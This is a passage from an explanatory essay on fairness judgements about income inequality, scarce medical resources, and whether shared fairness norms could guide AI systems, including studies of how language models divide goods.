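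Most Indian spectators left a lottery winner's money alone, but many Indians also blame wealth on selfishness, and people who do so tend to find inequality unfair. They may accept inequality from a prize that harmed nobody while objecting to a fortune they think someone made at others' expense.

The same survey asked about other causes of wealth. Worldwide, people ranked hard work and ability as the least important causes listed, and in both rich and poorer countries they ranked family opportunities highest. Support for government action to reduce income differences averaged 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across countries, this support was not clearly related to actual inequality but was strongly related to how unfair people thought the inequality was.

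This is some of the best international evidence for the thesis, although the two questions are close in meaning. People who want the government to reduce a gap will probably also call it unfair, whatever their original objection to it was.

Harrs and Sterba separate beliefs from principles more clearly. In their model, a tax takes the same proportion of everyone's income and the government divides the proceeds equally. A voter's preferred tax rate is

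τ = m + (ȳ − y) / γ

Here *m* is the rate she thinks fair, *y* her income, ȳ the average income and γ the weight she gives fairness. If she earns $10,000 less than average and γ is 100,000, she wants a rate 10 percentage points above the one she thinks fair. An egalitarian's fair rate is 100 per cent (the model ignores any effect of taxes on work) and a libertarian's is zero. A meritocrat's might be 80 per cent if she thinks incomes mostly reflect luck, and 20 per cent if she thinks they mostly reflect merit.

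The survey results fit this model well. Egalitarians' support for redistribution was 0.88 standard deviations higher than libertarians', nearly twice the difference between the lowest and highest income brackets. Meritocrats who attributed inequality to luck were as supportive as egalitarians, while those who attributed it to merit were at least as opposed as libertarians. These beliefs made less difference among people who were not meritocrats. The pattern was similar among rich and poor and among Biden and Trump voters. It also appeared among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium, although the Europeans' transfers were hypothetical. The thesis therefore describes meritocrats well, but leaves out disagreement between people who share beliefs about the causes of inequality.

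People may also believe what suits them. Richer people were less likely to say that the rich are selfish. In a study by Dong and Huang (2022), many participants chose not to make an effort to find out whether workers had had unequal opportunities. In experiments in Britain and the United States that Daniel Sgroi worked on, elite participants proposed lower taxes on the rich and smaller transfers to the poor, even when their own income was not affected. They did so partly because they wrongly believed they had earned their own high incomes. Such people may sincerely prefer fair inequality and still defend inequality that is unfair by their own standard.

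### Effort under unequal conditions

People who agree that effort should count must still decide what to do when circumstances affect how hard someone works. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) ran experiments on this with about 9,000 Americans. Pairs of workers did a simple task, and a lottery gave one worker 50 cents per item and the other 10 cents. In one condition, the workers learned their rate only after finishing. In the other, they knew it from the start, and those on the high rate completed about three times as many items as those on the low rate. Spectators, who knew all this, then divided each pair's earnings.

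Suppose the worker paid 10 cents per item completes 5 items and the one paid 50 cents completes 15, so they earn $8 together. Suppose also that the first worker would have completed 15 items at the higher rate.

| Spectator's view | Low-rate worker gets | High-rate worker gets | Estimated share of spectators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave earnings as they are | $0.50 | $7.50 | 16% |
| Pay for the work each actually did | $2 | $6 | 40% |
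| Pay for the work each would have done at the same rate | $4 | $4 | 28% |
| Pay everyone the same | $4 | $4 | 15% |

On average, spectators rewarded effort in the same way whether or not the low rate had discouraged the worker. The sample was large enough to rule out compensation of more than 0.8 per cent of the total payment. Spectators understood the effect of the rates, and even slightly overestimated it, but they did not know what this particular worker would have done at the high rate. When Andre told them that the worker would have worked harder, their average payments to the worker rose considerably. The shares in the table, which come from a model of such choices, suggest that most people would not adjust for discouragement even when they know about it.

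Andre found the same pattern in cases closer to ordinary life. In one, a black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion because his employer would never promote him anyway. Most respondents (81 per cent) called the circumstances unfair, but 96 per cent considered the unequal outcome fair. In another case, about someone who grew up in poverty and made little effort, the figures were 73 and 82 per cent. People who call an inequality fair may therefore mean only that the person with less did less, whether or not both had a similar chance to do more.

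People also accept gaps much larger than the difference in performance. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) reports experiments in which more than 7,000 Americans could move money from the winner of a competition to the runner-up. About a third moved nothing, and on average the winner kept about two thirds of the total. Participants accepted more inequality when performance decided the winner than when luck did, even if the winning margin was the smallest possible. A wider margin made little difference.

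Under equity, a winner who scored 101 points to the runner-up's 100 would get just over half the money. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets*, an earlier version of the study by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, suggested that spectators think the winner deserves everything because her performance determined the earnings. That seems true of only some spectators. If a third left everything with the winner and her average share was two thirds, the rest must have given her about half on average.

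### How widely the pattern holds

Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom argue that people "naturally" favour fair distributions over equal ones. Huang and Mo (2022), in *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*, use representative surveys from many countries to question whether one part of this claim, a meritocratic preference, holds generally. They define this preference as seeing more unfairness, and wanting more redistribution, when income differences come from luck instead of effort. They conclude that the preference is peculiar to WEIRD countries and, more narrowly, to English-speaking and Protestant European ones.

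The 60-country experiment supports the broader claim better than the narrower one, since meritocrats were nearly as common in Italy as in Australia. Jordan and Egypt don't fit either claim. Surveys can also miss meritocrats, because someone who thinks the rich were merely lucky may not ask the government to redistribute if she expects officials to keep the money.

In China, people may accept inequality for reasons that have little to do with principle. In *The Non-Meritocrats or Conformist Meritocrats* (2023), an earlier report of their experiment with Chinese and French students, Belguise, Huang and Mo attribute the Chinese students' reluctance to change a division to a feeling that they have little political influence. This reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business.

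Goudarzi and colleagues (2022) present evidence from more than 160 countries that free-market institutions lead people to favour equity. If they are right, a preference for unequal rewards partly reflects the economy people live in, which would weaken the claim that this preference is natural.

### The best reply, and objections to power and rank

Defenders of the thesis can grant that people disagree about what is fair. Their strongest argument is that people react differently to gaps of the same size depending on what caused them, which someone who cared only about size would not do. Workers seem to react the same way when their own pay is involved. The Adam Smith Institute's *Why do people care about inequality* describes a factory experiment in India in which workers tolerated pay differences that matched differences in output.

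This is a good argument against the view that people dislike all inequality equally, but it doesn't show that they have no objection to earned inequality. Bertram notes that people with less money may be vulnerable to domination by those with more. A factory owner who gets rich through skill and hard work can still buy the local newspaper, pay for the mayor's campaign and outbid everyone else for land. Her neighbours may agree that she deserves her income and still want a limit on it. The Ju/'hoansi have a similar concern when they belittle a good hunter's meat without denying that he killed the animal.

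People may also object to inequality, even when everyone has earned their income, because they believe it causes harm. *The immorality of too much money* (2025) lists research linking greater inequality to worse health, more homicide and less trust, though these links are correlations. In a 2014 Pew poll that the article cites, majorities in all 44 countries called the gap between rich and poor a big problem. The answers don't show whether people were thinking of unfairness, poverty, power or crime.

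Concern about rank can also make people accept inequality. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* that people resist transfers that change who has more. If one person has $6 and another has $2, transferring $3 to the poorer person halves the gap, from $4 to $2, but leaves that person ahead. Nomadic Tibetan herders, who trade little, were especially averse to such reversals. Someone who refuses the transfer may want to preserve the ranking without thinking the original gap was fair.

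Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom could reply that objections to domination or crime are not objections to inequality itself. They say that public debate confuses worries about inequality with worries about poverty and basic rights. But the factory owner has influence because she is much richer than her neighbours, so her neighbours would have reason to want a smaller gap even if they were sure she had earned all her money.

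## Who should get scarce medical resources

Unlike a bonus, a ventilator can't be divided between two patients, so equality in medicine usually means an equal chance in a lottery or a place in a queue. Need means urgency, or how badly a patient will fare without treatment. Some people also think patients can deserve priority for healthy living or service to others. This resembles equity, although patients have rarely contributed to the resource itself. Doctors also aim to save as many lives or years of life as they can.

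Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients, A and B. Treatment would raise A's chance of survival from 30 to 50 per cent and B's from 60 to 95 per cent.

| Principle | Who goes first | A or B? |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | anyone, by chance | either |
| Waiting list | whoever registered first | depends on the dates |
| Sickest first | whoever is worst off without treatment | A |
| Most lives | whoever's chance of survival rises most | B |
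| Most life-years | whoever gains the most expected years | depends on their ages |
| Past conduct | people who lived carefully or served others | depends on their histories |
| Instrumental value | people whose work others rely on, such as nurses in an epidemic | depends on their jobs |

Treatment raises patient B's chance of survival by 35 percentage points, but it raises the sicker patient A's chance by only 20. Over a hundred such pairs, treating B each time would save 15 more lives. Someone who gives extra weight to the sicker patient should still choose A if she values each point of A's chance more than 1.75 points of B's. Age can also reverse the result. If A would live another 50 years after surviving and B another 12, treating A gains 10 expected life-years and treating B gains 4.2.

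Many guidelines rank patients by prognosis, meaning their chance of survival after treatment. This often gives the same order as ranking them by how much treatment improves that chance, but not always. A patient whose chance would rise from 90 to 98 per cent has a very good prognosis but gains only 8 percentage points.

### Doctors and lay people in Switzerland

In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people, mostly from German-speaking Switzerland, to rate allocation principles in three situations: 100 kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people with severe flu, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people.

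When asked about allocating kidneys, 84 per cent of lay people considered "sickest first" fair and 70 per cent considered a waiting list fair. Among general practitioners, 80 per cent considered prognosis a fair basis and 75 per cent considered "sickest first" fair. Lay people gave similar answers in all three situations, but the doctors' answers varied. For hip replacements, where nobody's life was at risk, 84 per cent of doctors favoured the sickest and 64 per cent accepted life expectancy as a criterion. Both groups rated lotteries, rewards for past service and priority for people who help pay for their treatment as very unfair.

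Some ethicists reject the two principles that lay people liked best. They argue that "sickest first" ignores whether treatment will work, and that waiting lists favour well-off people and invite corruption. Lay people may not have considered these objections. They may also have assumed that treatment would help the sickest patients at least as much as anyone else, in which case need and benefit would not conflict.

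### How a choice experiment works

Ratings don't show how much of one consideration people would give up for another. In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two invented patients whose age, job, risk and other attributes vary at random. Researchers then estimate a model such as

P(chosen) = b₀ + b₁ · (over 65) + b₂ · (key worker) + b₃ · (high risk of death) + …

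Each attribute in brackets equals 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. Each *b* after the first is the average change in the chance of being chosen compared with a reference patient, such as a 25-year-old. Since the attributes vary independently, older patients are no more likely than younger ones to be key workers, so the estimate for age does not include the effect of occupation.

An average effect can hide disagreement among respondents. Suppose every pair contains one older and one younger patient, who are otherwise alike on average. If 60 per cent of respondents always choose the older patient and 40 per cent always choose the younger, the effect of being older is 20 percentage points. The effect is also 20 points if every respondent chooses the older patient six times out of ten.

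### Vaccines in 13 countries

For *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities* (2021), Duch, Roope and colleagues ran an experiment with 15,536 adults in countries including Brazil, China, France, India, Uganda and the United States. Each person made eight choices between possible recipients who differed in age, income, occupation, risk of dying from COVID-19, and risk of catching and spreading it.

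Across all countries, respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose key workers than people without a job. A high risk of death and a high risk of spreading the virus each added about 15 points, and being over 65 rather than 25 added about 10. In most countries, respondents also favoured people with low incomes, especially in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India and Uganda. The weights were similar among rich and poor, old and young, and left-wing and right-wing respondents.

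Chinese respondents were an exception on age, putting the young ahead of the old. Duch and colleagues note that the Chinese sample was mostly young, and that respondents may have worried about giving a new vaccine to old people. If the second explanation is right, Chinese and British respondents could agree about protecting the vulnerable but disagree about whether the vaccine would do so.

Regional differences over age also appeared on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. In results published in 2018, visitors from East Asian countries such as China and Japan favoured the young less strongly than Western visitors, and Latin Americans favoured them more strongly. Chinese respondents favoured the young unusually strongly in the other study, so neither result establishes a general Chinese attitude to age.

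In late 2020, governments disagreed about vaccine priorities more than the respondents did. Britain planned to vaccinate mainly by age, while a French expert committee recommended including shop, school and transport workers. These differences later narrowed as countries extended their lists. Duch and colleagues knew of no government that gave explicit priority to people with low incomes.

At least two thirds of respondents in every country wanted only the government to distribute vaccines, but many of them would apparently consider buying one privately. About half of respondents said they would consider doing so to avoid a six-month wait. The share ranged from 18 per cent in France to 79 per cent in India and Uganda.

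### Ventilators

Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe which of two patients should get the only ventilator. (Triage means deciding whom to treat first when not everyone can be treated.)

| Patient's attribute | Change in chance of getting the ventilator (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival, not 20% | +29.9 |
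| 75 years old, not 25 | −28.3 |
| Has children | +9.4 |
| Is vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | +3.8 |
| Is overweight | −3 |
| Has a disability | −1 (not significant) |

Respondents gave far more weight to survival and age than to past conduct or service. They also gave no advantage to a patient who was already on the ventilator, although taking a ventilator away from a patient is among the practices experts dispute most and is illegal in some European countries.

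The experiment can't show how people would choose between A and B, because both patients would almost certainly die without the ventilator, making their needs equally urgent, and the one with the better prognosis also gained more. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents gave 5.0 to treating those with the best prognosis and 4.2 to treating the sickest first, so many people evidently consider both fair. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, likewise found that Americans agreed with both doing the most good and prioritizing the worst off when hospitals first hand out resources.

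The appropriate rule may also depend on the resource. In *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of Americans and Britons, majorities gave ventilators to patients with a better chance of survival but vaccines to people at higher risk of severe illness. Both choices could reflect a consistent aim of saving lives, because a vaccine does the most good for someone who would otherwise become very ill. They could also reflect a concern for need, limited to patients whom treatment can help.

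### When people may refuse to choose

Most of these experiments make respondents pick one of two patients. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands* acknowledges that this prevents egalitarian values from influencing the answers. Someone who thinks doctors should toss a coin must still choose a patient, and the model estimates weights from her choices.

In Keßler and Krumpal's study, respondents could choose a lottery in half of their decisions. Respondents chose it in only 20 per cent of pairs, but 62 per cent of them chose it at least once. Many people therefore seem willing to leave the decision to chance when patients are similar, even though respondents rated random selection the least fair of the eight procedures, at 2.4.

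Opinion looks much more divided in Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022), *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*. They surveyed representative samples of 1,000 people each in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, along with 7,599 visitors to the Moral Machine website from 20 countries. Respondents rated five criteria for allocating ventilators (prognosis, age, quality of life, and past and future contributions as a health worker), as well as a lottery and a queue. Awad and colleagues counted a criterion as accepted if a person rated it above both.

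In the representative samples, 23 to 35 per cent of people accepted none of the five criteria and 12 to 23 per cent accepted all of them. These were the two largest groups in every country. Most of the opposition to triage came from people who preferred the queue, since few liked the lottery. The method may exaggerate the division, because someone who gives the queue 60 points out of 100 and prognosis 59 counts as rejecting prognosis. Prognosis was the least controversial criterion. Priority for health workers had little support, although they were among the favoured groups in the vaccine experiment.

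Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic that had 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names at random, and the other half read that independent doctors would select the nurses who would benefit most, so no respondent compared the two procedures directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' selection.

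The committee scored higher in every country, but the gap was 30 points in Chile and 7 in India, where both procedures were popular. The nurses' medical histories could differ, so the result doesn't show that people reject equal chances among equals. Widely cited recommendations from 2020 proposed lotteries only for patients with a similar prognosis. However, an earlier study of Dutch students suggests that people resist lotteries even then. Most said two patients were equally deserving, but only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin.

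### Age and lifestyle as reasons for priority

The widest international evidence on personal characteristics comes from Rogge and Kittel (2016), *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, who analysed answers from 36,199 people in 28 countries. Respondents said which of two equally sick patients should have heart surgery first, or that the difference between them should not matter. (Rogge and Kittel left out the few who favoured the older patient, the smoker or the patient without a young child.)

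| Who should go first | All countries | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old before 70-year-old | 46% | Philippines, 71% | not given |
| Non-smoker before heavy smoker | 42% | Philippines, 78% | Russia, 19% |
| Parent of a young child before someone without one | 40% | Philippines, 73% | Netherlands, 19% |

Earlier studies that made participants choose between patients found that large majorities favored younger patients and those with healthier habits. Yet most people in other studies rejected a general policy of treating the young first. People may accept age as a tiebreaker between two otherwise similar patients without wanting hospitals to rank everyone by age. Rogge and Kittel also report that most people put medical criteria, such as the severity of an illness, ahead of personal characteristics and reject economic criteria, such as the cost of treatment.

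In some studies of welfare, people give less weight to self-inflicted need, but surveys about illness are inconsistent. In one German study, 90 per cent of students wanted to take lifestyle into account, compared with 25 per cent of respondents in a Swedish survey. Some of this difference probably comes from the questions. A respondent may put a non-smoker first because she blames the smoker or because she expects surgery to help the smoker less.

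Self-interest explains some answers about smoking but not those about age. After controlling for other characteristics, Rogge and Kittel estimated that 25 per cent of smokers and 47 per cent of non-smokers would put the non-smoker first. People over 70 were slightly more willing than others to put the young patient first, but retired people were less willing, so the two effects partly cancel out for retired people over 70.

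### Official rules for the same conflict

Pandemic guidelines differ most over age. According to Awad and colleagues, some consider age only as evidence of prognosis, others use it to break ties, and others exclude everyone over 85, or over 75 if the shortage gets worse. In March 2020, Italy's society of intensive care doctors said that an age limit might become necessary. Guidance it helped write in January 2021 rejected fixed age limits and called for assessing the patient as a whole.

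Germany tried to settle the matter by law in 2022, when it added a rule to its Infection Protection Act requiring doctors to decide by short-term chances of survival alone. The rule prohibited them from considering age, sex or disability, the news site osna.fm reports. Doctors could not use age to choose between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same chance of surviving the illness, although most participants in Keßler and Krumpal's experiment would probably have chosen the younger patient.

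The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports that the Federal Constitutional Court declared that rule void in an order published in November 2025 because it infringed doctors' freedom to practise their occupation. The court found that the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule, but it did not decide whether the rule was fair. The dispute is therefore partly about who should make the choice. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform protection against discrimination. The medical association in Bremen welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025).

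Organ allocation needs permanent rules. The Swiss regulation, in the 2016 version that Krütli and colleagues describe, gives first priority to patients whose lives are in immediate danger, no matter how much more others would benefit. Second priority goes to those who would benefit most, and waiting time matters only if patients are otherwise tied.

Other systems add up points, so a large advantage on one criterion can outweigh a small disadvantage on another. Suppose a score gives equal weight to the risk of death without treatment and the chance of survival with it:

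A: (100 − 30) + 50 = 120

B: (100 − 60) + 95 = 135

B scores 15 points more than A, which is the difference between their gains. Adding urgency and prognosis with equal weights therefore ranks patients by benefit. If urgency counted twice, A would win by 190 to 175. The American lung score introduced in 2023 gives urgency and survival after transplant equal weight, but it measures them over different periods and adds points for other factors, such as being hard to match with a donor.

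Lotteries are usually used only after other criteria have been applied. During the pandemic, the US National Academies said that random selection could be fair if there was too little vaccine for everyone in a priority group. For scarce COVID-19 drugs, Pennsylvania endorsed a weighted lottery, which gave some patients a better chance than others.

### Why there seems to be more agreement than about income

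People probably agree more easily about vaccines than about pay because nobody in the experiments had earned the vaccine. Equity therefore gives little guidance, and the disputes over performance and luck that are common with income hardly arise. Researchers also tell participants each patient's risks, while people who judge incomes must guess why some people earn more. Most importantly, need and benefit often coincide. An old person at high risk from COVID-19 needs a vaccine more than a healthy student and gains more from it.

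It is unclear whether countries differ less over medicine than over income. Country explained only 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in Rogge and Kittel's data on medicine, but also only about 5 per cent of the variation in ideal pay ratios. These figures come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

Agreement about each attribute also doesn't settle cases in which attributes conflict. In the vaccine experiment, a 25-year-old teacher at low risk gets about 20 points for her job. A retired person over 65 at high risk of death gets about 25, with 10 for age and 15 for risk. Slightly different weights in another country could reverse this five-point difference. The ventilator experiment produces an even smaller gap. A 25-year-old with a 20 per cent chance of survival loses 29.9 points to a 75-year-old with an 80 per cent chance but gains 28.3 for age, leaving the older patient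 ahead by 1.6. Someone who only wanted to save the most lives would clearly choose the 75-year-old. These calculations assume that age matters equally at every level of risk, which respondents may not believe.

The samples leave out many poor and rural people. Everyone in the vaccine experiment had internet access, the samples from India and Uganda were mainly urban, and educated people were overrepresented in most countries. Weighting can correct for the underrepresentation of less educated people, but it cannot show how people without internet access would have answered. Keßler and Krumpal's participants had an average of 16 years of education and answered in English. Poorer and richer respondents in the vaccine experiment gave similar answers, which is some evidence that income itself makes little difference. But a farmer who lives a day's walk from a clinic may have reasons to care about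 queues or distance that an online respondent in Kampala lacks.

People may also agree less when the recipients include foreigners. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, found that people in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States favoured health workers and people with medical conditions, but also put citizens before non-citizens. In an American survey from April 2021, reported in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, 67 per cent of respondents wanted enough vaccine for people in the United States even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. But most respondents from the richer countries that Duch and colleagues surveyed supported donating at least a tenth of their country's vaccines to countries in need.

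## Whether shared fairness tells an AI how to divide

Hospitals and governments have had to write down who gets a scarce ventilator or vaccine first, even where much of the public agreed. An AI system that hands out resources might seem to need no such rule if everyone already shares a commitment to fairness that it can follow. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People everywhere are committed to dividing things fairly.
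2. The commitment has the same content everywhere.
3. That content, together with the facts of a case, picks out one division.
4. An AI should make the division that the commitment picks out.

If all four are true, Anna, Ben and Carla could accurately describe their farms and their 120 sacks of grain to the system, and it could work out the one fair division without further instructions.

### Testing the premises

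The first premise has the most support. Fehr and Wu consider it largely settled that people have real preferences for fairness, and they cite evidence from broad populations that purely selfish people are a minority. The premise describes societies better than individuals. Many players in dictator games give nothing, but none of the fifteen small-scale societies in the first field project fitted the selfish model.

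Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as content. If it means only that people should get their due, or that like cases should be treated alike, the premise is probably true. But Anna, Ben and Carla can all accept that and still demand different shares, so the third premise is false. If the content includes a rule such as equality, equity or need, it comes closer to settling the division, but people don't share it. In their 60-country experiment, Almås and colleagues found substantial support in many countries for libertarian and egalitarian views as well as the meritocratic one. The argument seems to work only because "content" can be read vaguely in the second premise and specifically in the third.

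Even if everyone accepted the same rule, the AI would still need further instructions. The table lists five choices and how each could change the division.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | equity: 60/40/20 | need: 20/30/70 |
| Measure, under equality | the same for each household: 40/40/40 | the same for each person: 20/30/70 |
| Comparison group, under equality | the three households: 40 each | also the household up the valley whose crop failed: 30 each |
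| Luck, under equity | it counts: 60/40/20 | it doesn't count: 48/48/24 |
| Default | leave the grain where it grew: 60/40/20 | split it equally: 40/40/40 |

In the row on luck, 20 of Anna's 60 sacks came from a storm that watered only her fields. Someone who thinks this luck shouldn't count would divide the harvest in proportion to 40, 40 and 20. The AI can't settle whether rain should count by gathering more facts, even an exact record of the rainfall.

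The default is what the system does when it lacks a fact or the farmers reject its proposal. No default is neutral. In the spectator experiments, for example, leaving the money alone meant that one worker got nothing.

People agree more about medical priorities than about income, but there too, slightly different weights on age and risk can reverse who goes first.

### Four replies

Shared fairness could be useful even if it doesn't pick out a single division, because it rules out many. There are 7,381 ways to divide 120 whole sacks among three households. If the AI keeps each household's share between the smallest and largest amounts that household would get under equality, equity and need, only 451 remain. The AI could no longer give everything to Anna or nothing to Ben.

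This may be the most that an AI can take from shared fairness alone. But Anna could still get anything from 20 sacks to 60, and the limits depend on the choices in the table. These limits exclude 48/48/24, which a meritocrat who ignores the storm would call fair. They allow the fourth household up to 50 sacks, but only if someone has first decided that it has a claim.

Another reply is that people agree on which rule fits which relationship, so the AI only has to identify the relationship. The evidence supports a loose version of this claim at best. Even if the strict version were true, the farmers would argue about their relationship instead of the rule. Anna gets 60 sacks if they are business partners and 20 if they are kin, so she and Carla have reason to describe the relationship differently.

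The context also includes how severe a shortage is. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, note that medical guidelines aim for the greatest total benefit in a public emergency but give more priority to the worst-off in normal conditions. They set out mathematical principles that lead to such rules, and do the same for opposite rules that give the worst-off more priority as conditions get worse. An AI that correctly recognised a drought would still need to know whether to give the worst-off more priority or less.

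People might also come to agree if they reflected for longer. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a guaranteed minimum after discussion, although they then had to decide how high it should be. But Rawls, Harsanyi and Nozick reached incompatible conclusions about justice after years of reflection. *Justice After Identity* (2026) finds no uncontested algorithm for justice in the modern literature, only principles that routinely conflict.

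Individual opinions are not always settled either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites studies of kidney allocation in which people's answers were diverse and unstable. Unstable answers might mean that people can still be persuaded, or that they see something right in several rules, but an AI that has to divide the grain this autumn cannot wait to find out which.

Finally, a defender could say that this disagreement doesn't matter, because majority opinion doesn't make a division right. If most people in the valley thought that widows should get no grain, an AI that followed them would still treat widows unfairly. This is true, but it counts against the fourth premise, since a commitment that everyone shared could also be mistaken. If the AI should follow the correct principle instead of the popular one, someone has to decide which principle is correct, and experiments on what people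 accept can't show that. In practice, the farmers might get whichever theory of justice the system's developer found most convincing.

### Envy-freeness and proportionality

Many of the AI systems people now ask for advice are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. They will propose a division even if nobody gives them a rule. Researchers often judge these proposals by two criteria from the mathematics of fair division.

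A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share than their own:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people *i* and *j*

Here Aᵢ is what person *i* gets, and vᵢ is how much a share is worth to that person. A division among *n* people is proportional if everyone gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, as they themselves see it:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n

M stands for all the goods together. Despite the name, this criterion is unrelated to equity, because it ignores what anyone contributed.

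If each farmer wants as many sacks as possible and the AI hands out all the grain, only 40/40/40 meets either criterion. If grain beyond a household's requirement is worthless to it, 20/30/70 also meets both, since Anna would gain nothing from Carla's 70 sacks. Although Anna grew half the grain, 60/40/20 fails both criteria under either assumption, because Carla would rather have Anna's share and values her own at less than a third of the total.

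Hosseini (2023), in *The Fairness Fair*, argued that formal criteria like these should reflect how people perceive fairness. Several later studies have compared people and language models with the criteria.

### How language models divide

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 a set of small problems that people had answered in an earlier study. The paper illustrates the conflicts between fairness criteria with an example of two people and three indivisible items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

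| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| item 1 | item 2 | 45 / 40 | no envy |
| item 3 | item 1 | 35 / 35 | equal benefit |
| item 1 | items 2 and 3 | 45 / 65 | the most for the worse-off person |
| items 1 and 3 | item 2 | 80 / 40 | the greatest total |

The first two divisions leave an item unused. No division is proportional, because none gives both people at least 50.

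In problems of this kind, people often chose the division that came closest to equal benefit. (Hosseini and Khanna call this "equitability", but it is a form of equality, not equity.) The models rarely did so unless the division was also envy-free. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose from a list instead of working out a division, they consistently chose equal benefit, perhaps because an equal division is easier to recognise than to find.

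Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested three of the same models on tens of thousands of computer-generated problems, often with five people and 15 objects. When asked only to divide the objects fairly, the models mostly achieved a high total value but left people envious. GPT-4o's divisions averaged 92 per cent of the highest possible total. A standard algorithm reached 86 per cent, but when its divisions left one person envying another, removing one object from the other's share would always have ended the envy, a test that GPT-4o's divisions usually fell far short of meeting.

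The size of the problems may explain why these models produced envy-free divisions in one study and high totals in the other. Some people in the generated problems put higher values on everything, so maximising the total gives them more. The numbers alone don't show whether such a person needs the objects more or just likes them more.

Cookson and colleagues also described the recipients as siblings sharing heirlooms or as teams sharing machines, which made little difference to the models' choices. If people share a view of which fairness rule suits which relationship, the models did not apply it here. But the descriptions were brief and mentioned neither need nor contribution, so they gave the models little basis for choosing a rule.

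In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to newer models and 150 human participants, mostly from the United States and Canada. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure. In one example, the treasure was worth $236 to the participant and their own share was worth $73. The share was proportional because it was worth more than $59, a quarter of the total, but the participant might still have preferred another pirate's. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to swap.

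The models' answers matched individual participants' answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question would match 50 per cent of the time. More advanced models did not match people better. The models matched people most often when the share was very small or very large, which was also when people agreed most with one another.

People accepted about half of the shares that met only weaker criteria, while most of the models accepted far fewer. A model negotiating for someone might therefore refuse a deal that the person would have accepted. Some people also agreed to swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

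Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because participants answered the same question differently and no single answer can match them all. When Han and colleagues trained one model on the human answers, it mostly learned to give the most common answer. The study also did not test merit or need, because no pirate had done more to find the treasure or was hungrier than the others.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied the reasons for need and had 14 models divide $10,000 among people who asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job. Those who blamed something like heavy drinking got another $691 less, but saying they were in treatment raised their share by $795.

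This pattern resembles public opinion about who deserves welfare, although Lukk did not ask people to divide money among the same requests. All the requests were in English and set in the United States. Someone who thinks needs count equally whatever caused them would reject the models' divisions, and Lukk is concerned that models reproduce such judgements about who deserves help.

When requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, most models gave everyone the same amount, as treating like cases alike requires. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits became much rarer, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. That gap is small compared with the effect of the cause of need, but it suggests that a test that varies only the names can make a model look more even-handed than it is.

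In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Most gave a large share of the tasks to the recipients that produced the best results for their cost. The Gini index of tasks per recipient ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, compared with 0.18 when tasks were assigned at random.

Shi and colleagues measure fairness by equality alone, so they regard these divisions as unfair. A meritocrat might think that better workers should get more work. But even on a score that combines equality with output, only five of the models did better than random assignment. Adding threats or temptations to the instructions made the divisions more equal, although neither gave any recipient a better claim.

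### The same model in different languages

*Justice After Identity* asks whether a model that has learned from writing by people in many social positions can reason impartially, or merely averages their opinions. A model that consistently did either should give much the same answers in any language.

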